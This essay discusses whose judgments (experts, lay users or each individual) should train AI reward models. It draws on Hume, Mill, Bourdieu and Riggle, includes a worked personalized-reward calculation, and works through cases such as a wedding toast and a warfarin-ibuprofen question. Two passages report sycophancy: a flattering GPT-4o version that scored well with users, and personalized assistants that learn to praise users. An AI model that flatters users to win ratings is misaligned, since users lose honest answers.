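The method that trained Arena's image generators to please its users would work just as well with votes from art critics, so developers have to decide whether they want the approval of experts, users as a group or each user individually. They could also ask experts and users different questions and keep the answers separate. People disagreed about expert and popular judgment long before AI, and the best-known arguments are about poetry, wine and pleasure.

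### Expert approval

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume thought beauty was a feeling in the observer and not a property of the object, which seems to imply that nobody's taste can be wrong. Yet he expected readers to dismiss anyone who rated John Ogilby, a minor poet, as highly as John Milton. He concluded that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of "true judges", who are rare. A true judge has good sense, notices fine details, has practice in the art, has compared many works and is free from prejudice.

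Hume illustrates sensitivity to detail with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a cask and call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that the men's palates would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the cask, but it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. Each man missed the taste the other noticed, so a survey asking whether the wine tasted of leather would have recorded a disagreement between the two experts, even though each was right about the taste he did notice.

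Poetry has no key to find. Hume's substitute is the rules of art, which are generalisations about what has pleased people in many countries and ages. A critic can show a doubter that a principle he already accepts in one poem also applies to another. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste* (2010), an essay that builds on the work of the philosopher Jerrold Levinson, turns the theory into a procedure:

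1. Find works that have pleased very different people over a long time.
2. Find people who appreciate those works, understand why they are good and have the five qualities of a true judge.
3. Rely on those people's verdicts about other works.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes an old objection that starting with works that have lasted helps with. The theory looks circular if good art is whatever good critics endorse and good critics are those who endorse good art. Choosing critics by their five qualities avoids the circle but leads to a regress, because someone has to judge whether a critic is sensitive or unprejudiced enough. Hume replied that these are questions of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. Hodgson gathered such evidence by serving wine judges the same wine repeatedly, and many did badly on the test.

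John Stuart Mill argues in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that two pleasures should be compared by people who have experienced both, since someone who knows only one has nothing to compare it with. If all or almost all of these people clearly prefer one pleasure, it is the more valuable. If they disagree, the majority's view is final. Unlike critics who give marks for excellence, Mill's judges say which pleasure they would choose for themselves.

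Mill's appeal to people who have experienced both pleasures is weakened because these people have often selected themselves. If 1,000 people try opera and only the 100 who love it go often enough to count as experienced, nearly all the experienced judges will prefer opera, even though nine in ten of those who tried it didn't love it. Mill requires his judges to be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures. That could exclude the other 900, but then his claim about what experienced people prefer would be very hard to disprove.

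The case for experts is stronger when they notice something that will matter to the user later. Bordeaux critics try to predict how a young wine will age, and a structural engineer can spot a weakness in a balcony that looks fine to its owner.

### Why a user might ignore the experts

The people who laughed at the two tasters presumably couldn't taste the leather, so it didn't spoil the wine for them. In 2002 Levinson asked why anyone should care what ideal critics enjoy. His answer, according to *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste*, was that their judgments can lead other people to greater pleasure. An expert's verdict is then a prediction of what other people will enjoy, and according to the essay, such predictions become useless if people's capacities for enjoyment vary too widely. Finer perception also isn't always an advantage. In the essay's example, women with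 four types of colour receptor instead of three may see clashing patches on a surface that looks uniform to everyone else.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *Distinction* (1979) that cultivated taste comes largely from upbringing and education, and that it marks people as members of a higher class while appearing to be a natural gift. If so, experts such as the writers who judged AI passages may agree partly because they had similar schooling.

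Bourdieu's account of where a taste comes from does not settle whether people who have it are detecting anything real. In Hume's story, two men taste leather and iron in a wine, and a key on a leather thong is later found in the cask. They would have been right even if they had learned about wine in a rich man's house. Bourdieu's objection is much more damaging when there is no outside evidence that the experts are right.

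### Lay approval

The simplest argument for lay approval is that an assistant exists to serve its users. A parent who asks for a bedtime story need not prefer the one a novelist would choose. Expert training may also change people's taste without improving it, in which case experts are just another group with its own preferences.

Hume gives this position some support, though he believed true judges are rare. He thought the Italian poet Ludovico Ariosto pleased readers despite his incoherent plots. But he added that if readers enjoyed the incoherence, it could not be a fault, and critics would have to change their rule against it. By the same reasoning, if readers keep enjoying the smoothness that some writers dislike in AI prose, those writers should reconsider.

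It matters whether the enjoyment lasts. Hume thought that some showy kinds of beauty please at first but soon become tiresome, and he recommended reading an important work more than once before judging it. A vote cast right after reading can't show whether the appeal will last. Mill describes a related problem, in which people choose a "nearer good", such as an indulgence that damages their health, although they know it is less valuable. The flattering version of GPT-4o, which did well in OpenAI's tests with users, is a plausible modern example of both problems.

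A developer could ask the same users for another rating a month later. This would reveal delayed disappointment and still leave the judgment to the users, but it would miss errors they never discover. If a chatbot wrongly approved a combination of medicines that harms one in 1,000 people who take it, the other 999 would have no reason to change a favourable rating.

Developers could also ask what users would approve of if they had more knowledge and experience. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, argues that people are unlikely to know reliably how an ideal version of themselves would respond to an artwork. Their response depends on their character and life history, and refining their taste would change their character. A developer who claims to know what users would like if they were better readers is therefore mostly guessing. Such claims are safer when they concern facts,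 because hardly anyone would still want an answer after learning it was dangerously wrong.

### Individual approval

Experts and lay averages both ignore differences within a group. Hume accepted that some differences in taste are blameless, and that no standard can settle them. His example is a reader whose favourite author is Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. He thought people choose a favourite author as they choose a friend, because their temperaments are similar. An assistant that gives everyone the majority's favourite style will disappoint many people whose preferences are just as reasonable.

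In *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2015) gives another reason to respect individual taste. He imagines Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. An ideal critic offers to perfect Oliver's taste and give him access to all the beauty in the world. Oliver hesitates, because the change might weaken his attachment to works that have become important to him. Riggle also quotes the American painter Charles Burchfield, who loved the countryside around his home so much that he did not envy Italians their skies. Oliver may be missing something, but he still has a good reason to keep his taste as it is.

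This argument does not depend on the value of being different from other people. The philosopher Alexander Nehamas thinks a world in which everyone found beauty in the same places would be a nightmare. Riggle replies that if everyone's love for those things were genuine, it is hard to say what would be wrong. Levinson argued that ideal critics could keep distinct personalities, for instance by having different favourites among works of equal value. In *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, Riggle (2013) doubts that such choices would make their personalities distinct and questions whether uniqueness matters aesthetically. If Riggle is right, the problem with an assistant that writes in one style for everyone is that the style suits some people badly, not that it is uniform.

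### How a reward model can adapt to one person

An ordinary reward model gives a response one score for everyone, while a personalized reward model gives it a different score for each user. One way to build such a model is to measure several features of each response and learn how much each user cares about them. With only two features, the formula is:

reward for a user = (user's weight for brevity × brevity) + (user's weight for warmth × warmth)

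The model can learn to recognise brevity and warmth from everyone's data, so it needs each individual's data only to learn how much weight that person gives to each. Suppose reply A scores 2 for brevity and 0 for warmth, while reply B scores 0 for brevity and 2 for warmth. A user with weights of 1 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. By the usual formula, that user will choose A 73% of the time, and a user with the opposite weights will choose A 27% of the time. A single model trained equally on both users would predict 50%, which is wrong for both.

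The practical difficulty is that one person provides so little data. If someone prefers the shorter of two replies 60% of the time, a record of 20 choices will favour the longer replies about 13% of the time and be tied another 12%. A developer can reduce such errors by combining the user's choices with everyone else's:

estimate = [n / (n + k)] × user's own rate + [k / (n + k)] × average rate

Here n is the number of choices the user has made, and k is larger when users are more alike. Suppose people choose the shorter reply 65% of the time on average, and individuals' true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A standard calculation then gives a k of about 9 (0.65 × 0.35 / 0.15² − 1). The estimate for a new user starts at the crowd's 65%. If that user's first three choices are all for the longer reply, the estimate falls to 49%. After 90 choices, the user's own record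 has 91% of the weight in the estimate.

An assistant would need to learn many preferences for each user, not just one, since someone who wants short emails may want long explanations of tax rules. For most requests, most users would probably get a response close to the average lay preference, so individual approval may differ less from lay approval than it first appears.

More data would improve the estimates but could make flattery worse. In Defector's *It Really Matters If Somebody Has Bad Taste*, the book critic Becca Rothfield complains that people now feel entitled to praise for their tastes. A personalized assistant could learn which users want this praise. When a developer pools everyone's ratings, people who dislike flattery help limit it, but in a fully personalized system their ratings would no longer affect the responses given to people who like it.

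Shared standards could also weaken. Hume observed that many people have only a faint sense of beauty when left to themselves, but can enjoy a fine passage once someone points it out. An assistant that only matched its user's existing taste would offer few such discoveries. Even Riggle, who defends attachments like Oliver's, thinks people have good reason to welcome changes in taste, such as when a friend introduces them to a new band.

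### Separate approval

These positions conflict partly because a single rating has to cover several things. A developer could ask experts whether a response is correct and well made, and ask users whether they enjoyed it and found it useful. This division fits the fact that expertise is narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on Hume's view, becoming a good judge of epic poetry does not make someone a good judge of architecture. Similarly, a pharmacist's knowledge of drugs gives them no special authority over how friendly an answer should sound.

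In this invented example, the scores are out of 100:

| Reply | Correctness, judged by experts | Usefulness, judged by users |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 85 |
| C | 55 | 70 |

B beats C on both scores, so the developer can reject C without deciding which score matters more. The choice between A and B depends on the weight given to correctness. A wins if that is more than about 54% of the total, and B wins if it is less. The developer could instead require a minimum score for correctness and let users choose among the replies that pass, but the result would then depend on the minimum. A wins with a minimum of 80, and B wins with a minimum of 60.

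The main objection to separate approval is that someone still has to set the weights or the minimum score. Experts can judge correctness but have no special knowledge of how much usefulness a user should give up for it, and users cannot easily decide how much accuracy to demand when they don't know how much the errors would harm them. The scores may not be fully separate either, because users are likely to find an answer more useful if they believe it, whether or not it is true. An advantage of separate scores is that, if a company published both, outsiders could see when a reply had won because users liked it, despite its lower score for correctness.

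### A wedding toast

If a man asks an assistant to write a toast for his sister's wedding, an experienced speechwriter could tell him that it is too long or that the best joke comes too early, but would know nothing about his sister. Lay raters recruited online wouldn't either, and they might well prefer a polished toast that would suit any wedding. Hume wrote that an orator has to consider the views and feelings of a particular audience, and that a critic from another time or place must adopt that audience's position to judge the speech fairly. Neither the speechwriter nor the lay raters can do that without knowing the guests.

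The brother giving the toast knows whether its stories are true and whether the words sound like him, so his approval should count for most. Speechwriters could judge the length and structure separately. But his approval isn't enough, because the toast is also for the couple. A story about an old boyfriend might amuse him but upset his sister, and he may not realize that until he has told it. An assistant trained only to please him probably wouldn't learn to warn him.

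### An answer about a drug interaction

Someone who takes warfarin, a drug that reduces blood clotting, might ask whether they can also take ibuprofen for a sore back. Ibuprofen increases the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, so an answer that simply says yes is dangerous, however clear and friendly it is. The person usually can't detect the error, and may take the tablets without harm and remain satisfied with the answer.

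Pharmacists and physicians should decide whether the answer is correct. Bourdieu's objection is weak here, because clinical evidence can confirm or contradict their judgment, just as the key found in the cask did for the wine tasters. Experts may still disagree about details, such as how urgently to warn someone who has already taken one tablet. The physicians in HealthBench disagreed on more than a fifth of cases, so one expert's opinion is not enough.

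Users can show whether the warning was understandable. A developer would learn more by asking them what they would do next than by asking whether they liked the answer. The answer should also be personalized to the user's age, kidney function and other medicines. This requires information about the user, not about which answer they would prefer to hear. Separate approval works well for this request if the minimum for correctness is high.

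### A chapter of a novel

If an author of historical thrillers asks for a draft of her ninth chapter, an editor can check whether it contradicts earlier chapters or gives away the ending, and a historian can check the period details. Lay raters who read only this chapter would miss many of these problems. Hume thought a good judge must be able to compare all the parts of a work to see whether they fit together, which is a strong argument for paying someone to read the whole manuscript.

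Outside evidence helps little in deciding whether the chapter is good. Hume's best test is lasting admiration, and his main example is Homer, who had already pleased readers for two thousand years. The author cannot wait that long. The writers who compared human passages with passages from prompted AI agreed only moderately about which was better, and they might be the wrong experts for a thriller. Hume held that a work is good to the extent that it achieves its purpose, so regular thriller readers, who have little standing as literary critics, could be the best judges of whether a chapter builds suspense.

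Whose ratings matter therefore depends on what the author wants. If she hopes to sell the book, the enjoyment of thriller readers should count heavily. If she hopes to win a literary prize, she needs readers whose taste resembles the jury's. If she is writing for her own pleasure, she can ignore both groups. The assistant can't tell from the draft alone which of these purposes she has, and averaging the ratings of all three kinds of reader might produce a chapter that suits none of them.

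### Four questions for choosing raters

The toast, the drug answer and the chapter need different raters because the answers to four questions differ between them. A developer could ask the same questions about any kind of request before recruiting raters.

| Question | How to find out | What the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an outside check? | Look for records, tests or outcomes that don't depend on anyone's approval | The check can correct every group of raters and show which raters deserve more weight |
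| Does the quality show at once? | Ask users for a second rating later, and look for harms they could not have noticed | If opinions change or harms stay hidden, immediate votes are a poor basis for training |
| Do experts agree? | Have several experts judge the same responses, some of them twice | Close agreement lets a small panel set the standard, while stable disagreement suggests more than one standard |
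| Whose purpose does the response serve? | Ask what the response is for and whom it will affect | This determines which experts and which lay raters are relevant |

Agreement among experts is more convincing when there is also an outside check, because experts who trained together may share a mistake. Experts have little basis for overruling a user when there is no such check, the quality is immediately apparent, and only that user is affected. A private joke or the style of a diary entry would meet all three conditions.

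More data can show whether experts agree and whether users change their minds, but it can't settle a conflict between people's aims. The brother may want a laugh that his sister doesn't want him to have, and a developer who trains only on his approval is siding with him.
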